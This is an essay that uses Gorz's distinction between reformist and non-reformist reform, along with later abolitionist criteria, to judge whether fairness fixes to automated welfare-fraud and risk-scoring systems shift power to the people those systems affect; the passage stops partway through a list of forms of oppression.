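# Non-Reformist Reform as a Test for Algorithmic Fairness Fixes

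## Automated decisions, fairness fixes and the question of who decides

Non-reformist reform, a term from socialist and prison-abolitionist politics, means a partial change that takes power away from an institution rather than making it work better with its power intact. Some writers on technology now apply similar ideas to software that helps decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, bail or a visa. Complaints about such software often start with bias, and the usual remedies are fairness fixes such as better data, more equal error rates, a clearer notice or a right of appeal. To count as a non-reformist reform, a fix must not only reduce bias but also move some power from the people who run the system to the people it affects.

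### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about individual people, such as whom to investigate, detain, hire or pay. The definition includes "strongly shapes" because public bodies often deny that their software decides anything. From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted a tool called Smart Check, which labelled new welfare applications as worth investigating or not. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city states that there was no automated decision-making because one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Even if this is all true, the label did much to determine which applicants were investigated.

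British officials have drawn an even finer distinction, between referring a benefit claim for fraud investigation and selecting it for review. In October 2026 an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of those referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex, race and disability. In its reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave none of these figures and said that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick out claims for review in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements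 can be true, since a review of a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant whose file the model picks out still faces scrutiny because of the model.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) describes a repeated pattern among companies that sell automated decision tools. They promise full automation, and when errors turn up, they fall back on fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

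### Who stands where

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model is a useful example of who is involved in an automated decision, because outsiders have examined it unusually closely. The *operator* is the agency or company that runs the system and acts on its output, in this case the city. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The *vendor* builds the software, and Rotterdam built its model with help from the consultancy Accenture.

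For *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model file and analysed it. The city had trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The model ran 315 pieces of information about a person through 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. It then combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores. In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random.

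The *front-line official* opens the file or meets the person. In Rotterdam this was an income consultant. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the consultant investigated and determined whether the benefit was lawful; the score only helped decide who was invited. Officials like this can change what a system does in practice. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where introducing pretrial risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap, which inspecting the scores alone would not have revealed, arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

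The *decision subject* is the person the system makes a decision about. In Rotterdam, a high score could lead to a check of bank statements, or to a home visit at which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of the benefit. Few of the people investigated realised that a model had scored them.

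Even the model's inputs are disputed. The city says the model processed no data on age or health. Braun and colleagues, who had the full list of variables, report that it used age and mental health history. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two accounts may describe different versions, but the journalists' account deserves more weight because they had the actual file. Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021 and later abandoned a successor because it could not rule out that information such as language skills was standing in for nationality or origin.

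### An invented welfare office

Suppose a city welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year. Software from an outside vendor scores each one for suspected misreporting, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The office investigates the 1,000 applications with the highest scores and suspends payment during the investigation. It processes the other 9,000 as usual.

The figure of 1,000 is fixed in advance. If all 10,000 applicants filled in the form perfectly one year, the office would still investigate 1,000 of them and stop their payments.

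Suspending payments also harms people before anyone has established whether they are eligible. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, compared Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who seemed to have left the country. The process involved no risk score, but here too HMRC stopped payments before it had proof. It opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) calculates that HMRC had confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible claimants, against 54% in the pilot. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The same rollout saved £60 million, so an operator would understandably want to try again.

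Now suppose that claimants complain, a newspaper takes up the story, and the office decides it has to do something. It might adopt any of these:

- A clearer interface, or user-experience fix: the office rewrites its letters and web pages so that applicants understand what is happening to them, while the scoring and the control of it stay the same.
- More equal error rates, or a statistical fairness fix: the vendor adjusts the data, the model or the cut-off so that wrongful flags fall more evenly across groups.
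- A right to reasons and appeal: a flagged applicant can find out why the office picked the case and contest the decision before someone able to reverse it.
- A seat for claimants: people who depend on the benefit take part in running the system.
- Withdrawal: the office stops scoring applications.

Some offices combine transparency with bias correction. Amsterdam designed Smart Check so that staff could see which data had produced a label, and revised the model after tests showed bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some bias, including against women, remained in the live pilot, and that the city scrapped the system.

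### Algorithmic fairness, data justice, abolition

*Algorithmic fairness* is the study of when it is fair to use such software on people and how to make it fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, that a system treats one person or group worse than another, from non-comparative ones, that it treats someone worse than anyone should be treated, for example by being inaccurate or opaque. Comparative complaints have dominated since 2016, when the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American officials use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure the tool treated both groups equally, because a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each. Computer scientists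 soon proved that a tool can almost never meet both standards at once. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with forcing real corrections in a few cases but thinks its focus is too narrow. He leaves open whether it would be just to lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed if ProPublica had found no racial gap, but complains that a field built around comparing groups has little occasion to discuss the question.

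*Data justice* is an approach that judges data systems by their effect on social justice and power, not only by privacy or accuracy. Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, points to the early work of Oscar Gandy, who in 1993 described data systems as a means of control that sorts populations as well as monitoring them. A data justice researcher visiting the welfare office would start with the applicants and ask who gains from scoring them and why the city approaches poverty through fraud control. People who use the term disagree about remedies. Dencik argues that policy-makers and many campaigners in Europe have turned data justice into a matter of individual rights, such as each person's claims over their own data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and that this framing is poorly suited to addressing racism and poverty. Dencik wants a collective approach instead. Rights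 can still be useful, as when Dutch campaigners won a court case on human rights grounds against SyRI, a data system in the welfare sector.

*Abolition* here descends from movements against prisons and policing, mostly in the United States, which took the word from the struggle against slavery. Abolitionists object to prisons even when they are well run. They want society to rely on such institutions less and less and eventually do without them, and they put as much weight on building alternatives as on closing prisons. In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) draw on the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who applied this thinking to technology. They argue that wider access and greater transparency leave the basic premises of government data systems unchallenged. They prefer refusal, meaning a collective and continuing capacity to say no, but admit that this is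 hardest where people need the state most. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used faulty income averaging to claim that welfare recipients owed money, people who refused to respond could face debt collectors or deductions from their income.

Most abolitionist writers support some reforms, and prison abolitionists have campaigned to end cash bail, get people released and stop the construction of new jails. Abolitionists reject reforms that leave the institution stronger, and their way of telling the two kinds apart draws heavily on the French socialist André Gorz.

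### The question

People from these schools would quarrel over nearly every item on the welfare office's list. Part of the quarrel is about a prediction, namely that small improvements put off larger ones. Narayanan, who calls fairness work on hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", concedes that this prediction is hard to test. A narrower question is easier to get at, because much of the answer lies in rules, contracts and everyday office practice:

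*After the fix, who can decide what about whom, and who can change that?*

The question has a second half because an office can hand over a decision and take it back days later. It also leaves out some things that matter. An applicant who gets her rent money on time because the office corrected a faulty model is better off, no matter who controls the model.

Before any fairness fix, the welfare office's managers have decided to run 1,000 investigations and to stop payment during each one. The vendor's engineers have decided much of what goes into the score, perhaps without anyone at the office noticing that there was a choice to make. A front-line official decides whether a particular file shows misreporting. Applicants can decide whether to apply and how to answer the investigator's questions. Next year the managers could raise the number of investigations to 2,000, or buy a different model,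 without consulting applicants.

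## Reformist and non-reformist reform: the distinction and its criteria

The managers of the invented welfare office could let applicants comment on the letters, the waiting times and the staff's manners, and still set the number of investigations at 1,000 on their own. In the early 1960s, André Gorz thought trade unions were in much the same position, because employers invited them to discuss the effects of company policy but decided the policy themselves. His distinction between reformist and non-reformist reform draws heavily on that complaint, and prison abolitionists later adopted the distinction and changed it.

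### What Gorz meant

Gorz was writing for a French left that had spent decades predicting the collapse of capitalism, only to see the economy boom. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) describes him as disagreeing both with social democrats, who trusted elections and parliamentary deals to tame capitalism, and with those radicals who refused to fight for improvements in case a more comfortable working class lost interest in revolution. Gorz thought this refusal was self-defeating, because if the labour movement did not propose its own answers to problems such as regional decline or retraining, employers and governments would supply partial ones, decide how far these went, and come out stronger.

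Gorz set out his alternative in *Strategy for Labor*, which appeared in French in 1964 and in English in 1967. In the Spanish edition, *Estrategia Obrera y Neocapitalismo*, Gorz (1964) defines a reformist reform as one that subordinates its aims to a given system's criteria of what is rational and possible. A reformist drops any demand that the system could not survive, however great the need behind it. A non-reformist starts from the need and works out what would have to change to meet it. In the English wording that Engler and Engler quote, the starting point for such a reform is "what should be", not "what can be". Gorz admitted that the line between the two kinds is not always sharp.

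Many reforms would meet this definition alone, since anyone can demand what ought to be. But Gorz adds two claims about power in a footnote. A "structural reform", his other name for the kind he favours, always restricts the powers of the state or of capital and extends those of ordinary people. It is also, by definition, "implemented or controlled by those who demand it", and it creates new centres of democratic power, whether in a company, a school or a town.

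The idea therefore combines need, limits on the powerful, and control by the people making the demand. Gorz tends not to separate these, as if a demand rooted in need and won by workers would naturally restrict capital and leave workers in charge, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He asks whether it is reformist to demand 500,000 new homes a year, and answers that nobody can tell from the number. The state might subsidise private builders and guarantee their profits with taxpayers' money, or it might expropriate the landowners and make construction a public service, which would destroy an important source of private wealth. Both programmes could house the same number of people, but only expropriation would take power away from anyone.

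Extending the example shows that control is also a separate criterion. A ministry that expropriates the land, builds the homes and allocates them without consulting anyone restricts the power of landowners but gives tenants no say. If the tenants of a single block take over its management, they control their own homes, but landlords across the city keep their powers and most people who need a home still lack one.

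Gorz knew about the problem with the ministry. He insists that no nationalisation is a structural reform in itself, using the steel industry as his example. The industry was old and not very profitable, and the state already more or less controlled it. Buying it might simply do the owners a favour, since they could then put their money into something that was growing.

Gorz's contrast between subordinate and autonomous powers is perhaps the most useful part of the book for judging fairness fixes. Workers hold a subordinate power when management lets them help carry out a policy and discuss its results, but keeps them away from the decisions and criteria behind it. Having taken part, they find it harder to object. Workers hold an autonomous power when they can use the effects of a policy to challenge its premises. They can even do so in advance, because they can check all the data behind management's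 plans. A panel of applicants that is allowed to rewrite the welfare office's letters has a subordinate power. It would have an autonomous one if it could find out why the office chose 1,000 investigations and make the managers bargain over that number before the year began.

Gorz did not expect employers to give up this kind of power without a fight. Italian metalworkers had won some of it after nine months of struggle, and he thought they could use it only while they stayed mobilised.

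### From factories to prisons

The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen drew a similar distinction in writing about prisons, and is associated with the term "negative reform" from *The Politics of Abolition*, first published in 1974. Downes (1980), in *Abolition*, explains the strategy as using negative reforms to gradually reduce the power of the state. Positive reforms make prisoners' lives more comfortable, but abolitionists should in theory avoid them because they entrench the system.

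The distinction was less clear in practice. KROM, a Norwegian association for penal reform that Mathiesen helped to found, won prisoners the right to visits, furloughs and private telephone calls. These surely made prison more comfortable, but Downes counts them as benefits of negative reform because KROM won them by fighting for prisoners' right to work with outside groups. Downes also thinks that abolitionists worry obsessively about strengthening the system. That criticism seems fair if their theory would have required them to reject private telephone calls.

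Gorz wanted workers to build up new powers inside the factory, while Mathiesen mainly wanted the state to lose some of its own. In *The Abolitionist Stance*, a 2008 talk, Mathiesen argued that abolitionists must be willing to reject some claims about what a prison system needs. The parts of the system depend on one another, so anyone who criticises one of them, such as the security regime, soon hears that something else, such as public opinion, makes it necessary. A critic who accepts every such claim will end up leaving the prison as it is. He pointed out that partial abolitions had worked before, when Norway got rid of its youth prison and its forced labour system and the number of people locked up fell sharply.

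American abolitionists soon had cases in which a reform met some of the criteria but not others, as happens with housing. The Prison Research Education Action Project described two in *Time to Begin*, the opening chapter of its 1976 handbook *Instead of Prisons*. In one, Vermont closed Windsor Prison in 1975, which left the state without a maximum-security prison. But the prisoners remained incarcerated. The state sent 22 of them to secure federal institutions in other states and the rest to smaller prisons nearer home.

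Jerry Miller, who ran youth services in Massachusetts, emptied all but one of the state's juvenile prisons within three years by moving the young people into other living arrangements. Nobody had come closer to abolishing an existing prison system. Yet the handbook credits Miller's creativity and the powers the legislature had given him, not a movement of young prisoners. By the criterion in Gorz's footnote, this was not a structural reform, because the people it freed neither carried it out nor controlled it. That seems to me to be a weakness in the criterion more than in Miller's reform.

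Akbar (2023), in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, credits the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore with updating Gorz's idea. Gilmore describes non-reformist reforms as changes that unravel the net of social control rather than widen it. A reform can widen the net without anyone intending it. Suppose a court introduces electronic tags as a kinder alternative to jail. The jail population falls if judges tag people they would otherwise have jailed, but the court ends up supervising more people than before if judges tag those they would otherwise have sent home.

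Critical Resistance, an American abolitionist organisation, turned this way of thinking into a chart for sorting police reforms. The criteria are whether a reform reduces police funding, takes away some of the tools and technology police use, reduces the scale of policing, and challenges the belief that policing makes people safer. The chart classifies reforms that do the opposite as reformist.

The chart is quick to use, but it suits people who have already decided that they want less policing and eventually none. It is harder to apply to a welfare office, which pays people as well as investigating them. A smaller budget and fewer staff would look like progress, but applicants might wait longer for their money. Campaigners would first have to say which part of the office they want to shrink.

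### Five elements of a radical reform

Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals*, offer a fuller set of criteria, drawn from abolitionist campaigns and partly from Gorz. In their framework a radical reform does five things:

- It shrinks the system that does the harm. In Los Angeles, for example, a coalition stopped a $3.5 billion plan for new jails in 2019.
- It points to other ways of organising political, economic or social life. One school campaign, "counselors not cops", wants to remove police officers from schools and hire counsellors and other support staff.
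- It builds power among the people directly affected and shifts power to them. A coalition in Nashville trains residents in how the city budget works so that they can fight over it.
- It acknowledges past harm and tries to repair it, perhaps by compensating people or by making a change in the law retroactive.
- It improves the material conditions of the people affected, or at least does not worsen them. An immigration law that gives some people legal status and criminalises others because of old convictions would fail here.

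Most of this has some counterpart in Gorz, but repair is new. It comes from the abolitionist view that American prisons descend from slavery and convict leasing, and that reformers who ignore this history misunderstand the problem. Abolitionists also look mainly to the people whom police and prisons affect directly, who are often poor, Black or brown, rather than to the working class, as socialists traditionally did. Stahly-Butts and Akbar acknowledge that socialists or anarchists might draw up a different list, because what counts as radical depends on what you object to and what you want in its place.

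They also warn that no reform meets all five elements perfectly. Even their most promising example, Chicago's reparations ordinance for police torture, falls short. When they apply the elements, they offer "a discussion rather than yes or no declarations", because people have to judge, ideally together, how far a reform meets each one.

The elements can also conflict, and the framework includes no weights for them. Suppose a governor releases several thousand prisoners by decree. The system shrinks and the prisoners are much better off, but the governor keeps all the power and can fill the cells again next year. A campaign for community control might instead build real power over a decade while nobody gets out. I doubt any formula could settle which is better, and people in prison might reasonably prefer the decree.

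### Body cameras, element by element

Stahly-Butts and Akbar apply their framework to police body cameras. U.S. cities bought them in large numbers after the uprisings in Ferguson in 2014 and Baltimore in 2015, which followed the deaths of Michael Brown and Freddie Gray at the hands of police. By 2016, nearly half of police agencies had bought some.

Cameras do not shrink policing, because the money spent on them goes into police equipment. Axon, the largest manufacturer, almost quadrupled its sales between 2014 and 2018, with sales reportedly totalling $192 million.

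Cameras also do not point to another way of keeping people safe or holding officials to account. Using them suggests that the problem is individual officers, whom a recording will expose. Stahly-Butts and Akbar counter with the case of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. A bystander filmed his death, but the grand jury did not indict the officer.

On power, they argue that local officials adopted cameras from the top down, giving the communities most exposed to the police almost no meaningful say, and that the demand mostly did not come from movements or the people affected. This is a little overstated, because Michael Brown's family campaigned publicly for every officer on the street to wear a camera. Their point about who controls the recordings is stronger. New York's civilian review board, which investigates complaints against officers, found it nearly impossible to get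 footage because the police department ultimately controlled it. Officers also often fail to switch their cameras on.

A camera programme offers no repair to people whom officers have already hurt, because it records only what officers do after it begins.

That leaves material conditions, where the evidence matters most. Stahly-Butts and Akbar cite an eighteen-month study of more than 2,000 officers, which found no discernible effect on complaints or the use of force. They also cite a research review by Cynthia Lum and colleagues, which found no consistent or statistically significant effects on most measures of how officers and citizens behave. They report that police wearing cameras shot 991 people between January 2015 and early 2022. This last figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because as more officers wear cameras, more shootings will involve an officer with a camera, whether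 or not the cameras prevent any.

The research is also more mixed than this selection suggests. In a footnote, Stahly-Butts and Akbar list several largely supportive studies, including a 2018 randomised trial by Anthony Braga and colleagues. In that trial, Las Vegas officers with cameras drew fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of using force than officers without them. They also made more arrests and issued more citations, which an abolitionist would call net-widening.

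If the supportive studies are right and cameras do prevent some violence, cameras would do better on material conditions, which matters to the people officers would otherwise have hurt. The answers on the other four elements would not change. Critical Resistance would also still call cameras reformist, because the reasons given in its chart are that cameras raise police spending, give police more technology for watching the public, and make the police look accountable.

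A change in the rules, however, could shift power without changing the cameras. If a city passed a law that sent all footage directly to a civilian board and let the board discipline officers based on it, people outside the police would gain a power that the department now keeps for itself, while Axon would sell just as many cameras.

Stahly-Butts and Akbar warn against yes-or-no answers, but they end the discussion by saying flatly that body cameras are not a radical reform. The framework seems more useful for ruling reforms out than for ruling them in.

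### The same demand in different campaigns

In her later article, Akbar puts more weight on the campaign than on the measure it wins. She treats reforms as struggles over who governs rather than as ends in themselves. Liberal reformers, in her account, look for a legal solution and present it as neutral. Non-reformists look beyond the law, accept that they have opponents, and try to shift the balance of power. They also build mass organisations in which people learn to govern. The same demand can therefore be reformist in one campaign and non-reformist in another.

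A city could cut its police budget by the same ten per cent in two different ways. A mayor who is short of money might make the cut alone, freeze hiring for a year, and restore the funds when tax revenue recovers. Or tenants' groups and bereaved families might campaign for the cut, insist that the money go to housing, and learn to read the budget well enough to fight over it again the following year.

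Gorz thought much the same about wages and even about workers' control. Engler and Engler illustrate his view with a pay rise of a dollar an hour, which has a different meaning when workers win it through a bitter strike than when an employer grants it. Some critics go further, saying that only the struggle for a reform is transformative, never the reform itself. Engler and Engler suggest that Gorz's defenders could point to reforms that add to popular power once in place. They cite the writer Meagan Day's case for public health insurance in the United States. If workers no longer lost their insurance along with their jobs, they could be bolder with their employers, even if they had never campaigned for anything.

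I think the defenders are right about this, and lawsuits over prisoners' rights show why. According to *Time to Begin*, some reformists supported these suits to make prisons lawful and better at rehabilitation, while abolitionists supported them because they expected the rights to upset the balance of power inside prisons. If campaigners' aims determined the kind of reform, a single court ruling would count as both kinds. It makes more sense to look at what the ruling allowed prisoners to do that they could not do before.

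Still, whether a gain lasts depends a lot on the campaign. A law that barred the welfare office from stopping payments without proof would bind its managers no matter who had campaigned for it, but whether it was still in force ten years later might well depend on whether claimants had an organisation able to defend it. Winning can weaken such an organisation. As Engler and Engler point out, supporters often go home after a victory, politicians take the credit, and organisers who accept an invitation to help run the reform can turn into comfortable functionaries. Gorz expected this. He thought the system could eventually absorb any gain unless people quickly used it to press for the next one, and that they had to take the risk anyway.

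### How it differs from incrementalism, revolution and Fraser's remedies

Gorz cared more about a reform's direction than its size, and allowed that the changes might be sudden or gradual. This distinguishes his position from incrementalism, the view that change should come in small steps. If the welfare office replaced its entire computer system and retrained all its staff, its managers would have exactly the powers they had before, despite the size of the reform. A one-line rule that took away their right to stop payments during an investigation would reduce their power.

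Gorz ruled out an insurrection in the Europe of his day, but thought that a revolutionary seizure of power might be possible, or even necessary, later. In the meantime, partial victories would give workers some practice in running things. Some activists still adopt the idea because revolution is out of reach for now. Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary* quotes a 2021 manifesto by The Red Nation, a group of Indigenous organisers who turned to non-reformist reforms after concluding that they did not yet have the capacity for revolution.

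People who don't want a revolution can also use the distinction. Someone who wants to keep welfare offices permanently can still ask whether a reform gives claimants any power over those offices. But Gorz believed that partial struggles would fail without a picture of the alternative society to guide them, and Mathiesen and Gilmore knew which institution they wanted to abolish. Without such an aim, it is harder to tell whether a reform is a step in the right direction.

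The philosopher Nancy Fraser draws a related distinction between affirmative remedies for injustice, which correct unfair outcomes without changing the arrangements that produce them, and transformative remedies, which restructure those arrangements. Her distinction concerns how deeply a remedy changes existing arrangements, which is not quite the same as who holds power afterwards. For example, a government of experts could restructure an entire economy by decree and leave ordinary people with no more control than before.

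Fraser later borrowed Gorz's term for a middle course between the two, consisting of reforms that look affirmative but can lead to deeper changes under the right conditions. One of her examples is an unconditional basic income. It leaves wage labour in place, but if the payment were high enough, workers could afford to turn down bad jobs, and employers would have to offer better ones.

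## What power over decisions consists of

In the hypothetical welfare office, power over decisions is the ability to set what the office decides, the rule it uses and the consequences, and to change any of these without the applicants' consent. The managers can stop people's payments, but much of their power lies in decisions they made before any application arrived, such as buying the software and telling the vendor what it should look for. A fix can remove one part of this power and leave the managers the rest.

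### The operator's choices

At the welfare office, the power comes down to nine choices:

- Whether to run the system. The managers bought the software and can switch it off.
- What it predicts. The office looks for misreporting. It could have used much the same data to find people who are missing out on money they are entitled to.
- What data people must give. An applicant who won't hand over her bank statements gets no benefit, so the office can demand almost anything the law allows.
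- How many people it flags. The managers set this at 1,000 a year.
- What happens to them. The office suspends payment, when it could ring the applicant up and ask.
- Who may make exceptions. An investigator who spots an obvious typing error might be free to restore the payment that afternoon, or might need a manager's signature.
- Who hears appeals. This could be a colleague down the corridor or an outside tribunal.
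- Who may inspect the system. The managers can see the scores and error rates whenever they like, while a claimants' group has to ask.
- Who may change or repurpose it. Next year the office could use the same scores to pick people for home visits, or pass them to the police.

The managers do not hold all of these powers alone. Data protection law limits what they can collect, the city council sets their budget, and the vendor may refuse to show even the managers how the model works.

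Control over one choice can also weaken control over another. If an outside tribunal hears appeals but the managers decide what happens in the meantime, a claimant who wins after four months gets her money back but may already have lost her flat. The choice about changing the system is especially important because whoever holds it can often take back the other choices.

### Accuracy, discretion, influence and legitimacy

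Suppose 300 of the office's 1,000 investigations find a misreport, and a better model raises this to 600. Three hundred fewer people then lose their payments over an investigation that finds no misreport. This is a large improvement, but the managers still control every decision they controlled before.

An investigator's *discretion* is freedom to decide a case within limits that someone else sets. It can matter more to an applicant than anything in the model, but managers grant it and can withdraw it with a memo. The Kentucky judges who relaxed bail to different degrees after risk scores were introduced had stronger power, because the law gave them the decision on bail.

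*Influence* is the ability to change what the managers want to do. A claimants' group might persuade them to cut investigations to 800, but they might go back to 1,000 under a new director. The line between influence and power is blurred. If the director would lose her job for ignoring the group, it has some power over the number even though no rule gives it any.

*Legitimacy* is about whether people accept the office's power, or have good reason to. Clearer letters and politer staff could make the office much better liked without transferring any of its decisions to anyone else. Legitimate power still counts as power, so finding out who has it does not settle who ought to have it. An elected council, for example, may have every right to check benefit claims, and handing its decisions to an association of landlords would take power from the operator but make things worse.

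### Fairness on the operator's terms

Most definitions of algorithmic fairness require software to treat people of equal merit equally, whatever group they belong to. Kasy and Abebe (2021), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that "merit" in these definitions means whatever the decision-maker happens to care about. They start from a decision-maker who wants to maximise

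μ = E[W · (M − c)]

W is the decision about one person, 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not. M is merit, c is the cost of treating one person, and E is the average over everyone. For an employer, W = 1 means hiring the person, M is what the worker produces, c is the wage, and μ (mu) is profit.

For the welfare office, let W = 1 mean paying an application without investigating it. M is 1 if the application is correct and 0 if it contains a misreport. The office cannot see M in advance. It sees only X, the information it has about the applicant, and the software uses this to predict

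m(x) = E[M | X = x]

which is the share of correct applications among people whose information is x. (The vertical bar means "among those with".) The office does best by its own lights if it pays without investigation whenever m(x) > c and investigates the rest. Because the managers want 1,000 investigations, c here is simply the cut-off that leaves 1,000 applications below it.

Fairness then comes in as a condition on the rule. Kasy and Abebe concentrate on one called predictive parity:

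π = E[M | W = 1, A = 1] − E[M | W = 1, A = 0] = 0

A is the group, say 1 for women and 0 for men, and π (pi) is the gap between the two groups. The office meets the condition if the applications it pays without investigation are correct equally often for women and men.

Now suppose that 1,000 applications contain a misreport and the software finds every one. The office pays the other 9,000, which are all correct, whoever sent them, so π = 1 − 1 = 0 and the rule counts as fair. It would still count as fair if the 1,000 were all single mothers who had misread the same badly worded question, and if the office stopped their money for six months. Requiring equal error rates would not help them either, since a perfect predictor makes no errors about anyone. Likewise, an employer who could predict productivity perfectly and cared only about profit would hire fairly by definition.

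This is a strong argument against treating fairness as the final goal, but it depends on perfect prediction, and Rotterdam's model was far from perfect. When predictions are poor, a fairness condition can force an operator to give up the rule it prefers. Some definitions of fairness also avoid the problem by leaving merit out, such as one that requires the office to investigate the same share of women as of men.

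Kasy and Abebe also criticise fairness conditions for considering only how the algorithm treats people, even if unequal treatment would make up for inequalities elsewhere, and for ignoring inequality within the groups they compare. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data, they compared three sets of risk scores: scores shifted by a point in Black defendants' favour and against white defendants, the actual scores, and perfect scores that gave the maximum to everyone who went on to reoffend. Predictive parity improved from each set to the next. But they estimated that average jail time rose from 44 days under the actual scores to 57 under the perfect ones, and that the spread across the middle half of defendants grew from 25 days to 60.

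They add that racial inequality also grew at each step, but their own figures only partly support this. The gap in average jail time roughly doubled between the shifted and the actual scores, from 12 days to more than 23, and then stayed about the same. The estimates also assume that high scores were assigned effectively at random among defendants with similar records. Kasy (2026) calls this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration" in a set of lecture slides, *Fairness and machine learning*.

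### Working out whom a rule favours

If fairness takes the operator's objective for granted, we also need to ask who chose that objective. Kasy and Abebe propose a way to infer from a rule whose interests it puts first. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) had already done something similar for classifiers trained in the standard way.

Let Y be the outcome that matters to the applicant, measured in pounds. Y¹ is the outcome if the office pays her without investigation and Y⁰ is the outcome if it investigates, so Y¹ − Y⁰ is what she gains from being left alone. Imagine a planner who gives each kind of person a *welfare weight*, ω(X) (omega), which is how much a pound of gain to that person counts. The planner chooses w(X), the probability of paying someone without investigation, to maximise

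E[w(X) · (ω(X) · E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X] − c)]

where c is now the cost in pounds of letting one application through unchecked. The planner pays without investigation whenever the weighted gain is greater than the cost. An outsider who knows the office's rule can therefore work out what the weights would have to be for the rule to make sense:

- If the office pays people with information x, then ω(x) > c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x].
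- If it investigates them, then ω(x) < c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x].
- If it chooses among them by lottery, the two sides are equal.

Suppose that letting an application through costs the office £100 on average. An investigation would cost a homeowner with savings £50 and a single parent with rent due £400. If the office lets the homeowner's application through, the weight it gives her losses must be more than 100/50 = 2. If it investigates the single parent, the weight it gives her losses must be less than 100/400 = 0.25. The office is behaving as if a pound mattered over eight times as much to the homeowner as to the single parent, even if nobody there has ever thought so.

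The answer depends on the costs. If letting the single parent's application through cost more than £800 because it was much more likely to contain an expensive error, the same rule would be consistent with weighting the two women equally. An auditor would also have to estimate how an investigation affects different kinds of people, which few offices try to find out.

Kasy and Abebe describe the weights as one measure of people's effective social power. The weights seem better as a measure of who benefits from how power is used. If a kind manager decided alone to stop investigating single parents, the parents' implied weight would rise sharply. But the parents would have no more say than before, and the manager's successor could reverse the decision.

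Their other question, about who owns the data and picks the objective, is more directly about control. Kasy has since developed it in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), a brief for EfIP, a network of economists. The brief argues that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy controls AI, and that the people affected should share that control. Welfare applicants have little control by this standard. They supply most of the data, but they can't use it as leverage because they can't get the benefit without providing it.

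In a review of Kasy's book, the economist Autor (2026) points out that nobody needs a PhD in computer science to judge what objective a system maximises, based on what data and over what choices. That is a useful answer to operators who say the public couldn't understand. But it leaves out some of the choices on the welfare office's list, because a formula for the best rule doesn't cover who hears the appeal or who can rewrite the formula.

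### Domination and oppression

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, a 2021 paper that builds on Kasy and Abebe, considers a decision-maker whose own objective is to reduce inequality. If the welfare office's managers shared that objective, applicants might seem to have nothing left to complain about.

Republican political philosophers would disagree. (The name refers to a tradition of thought about freedom, not the American party.) They think people are unfree whenever they live under a power they do not control, which they call *domination*. On the more familiar liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. For republicans, a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could stop being gentle at any time. They also think interference need not make people unfree if they control the interference.

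Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies this to AI systems in fields such as healthcare and public administration, and finds three sources of domination. Those who build and deploy a system make decisions that affect everyone else. Technical limits, such as models nobody can understand, make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Wider social conditions leave the people affected with little ability to contest what happens to them. Maas concludes that making a system more explainable and inviting people to take part voluntarily are not enough.

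By this account, the 9,000 applicants whom the office pays as usual are under the same power as the 1,000 it investigates. Applicants do have some control over the office because they can vote for the council that runs it, which makes a public office different from a private company. But the number of welfare files an office opens rarely decides an election, and claimants are a small minority of voters. It seems more accurate to assess how much control they have over each choice than to call the whole office either democratic or dominating.

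The American philosopher Iris Marion Young put domination alongside a second injustice, *oppression*. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, carries both over to data systems. Domination denies people self-determination, meaning a part in setting the rules they live under. Oppression denies them self-development, meaning the chance to learn and use their abilities and to have others hear them. Young described five forms of it:

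- Exploitation, when one group's work benefits another. Naudts gives the example of poorly paid workers who filter violent material so that others can have safer AI products.
- Powerlessness, or having no authority or status, even indirectly, in deciding the rules one works and lives by.
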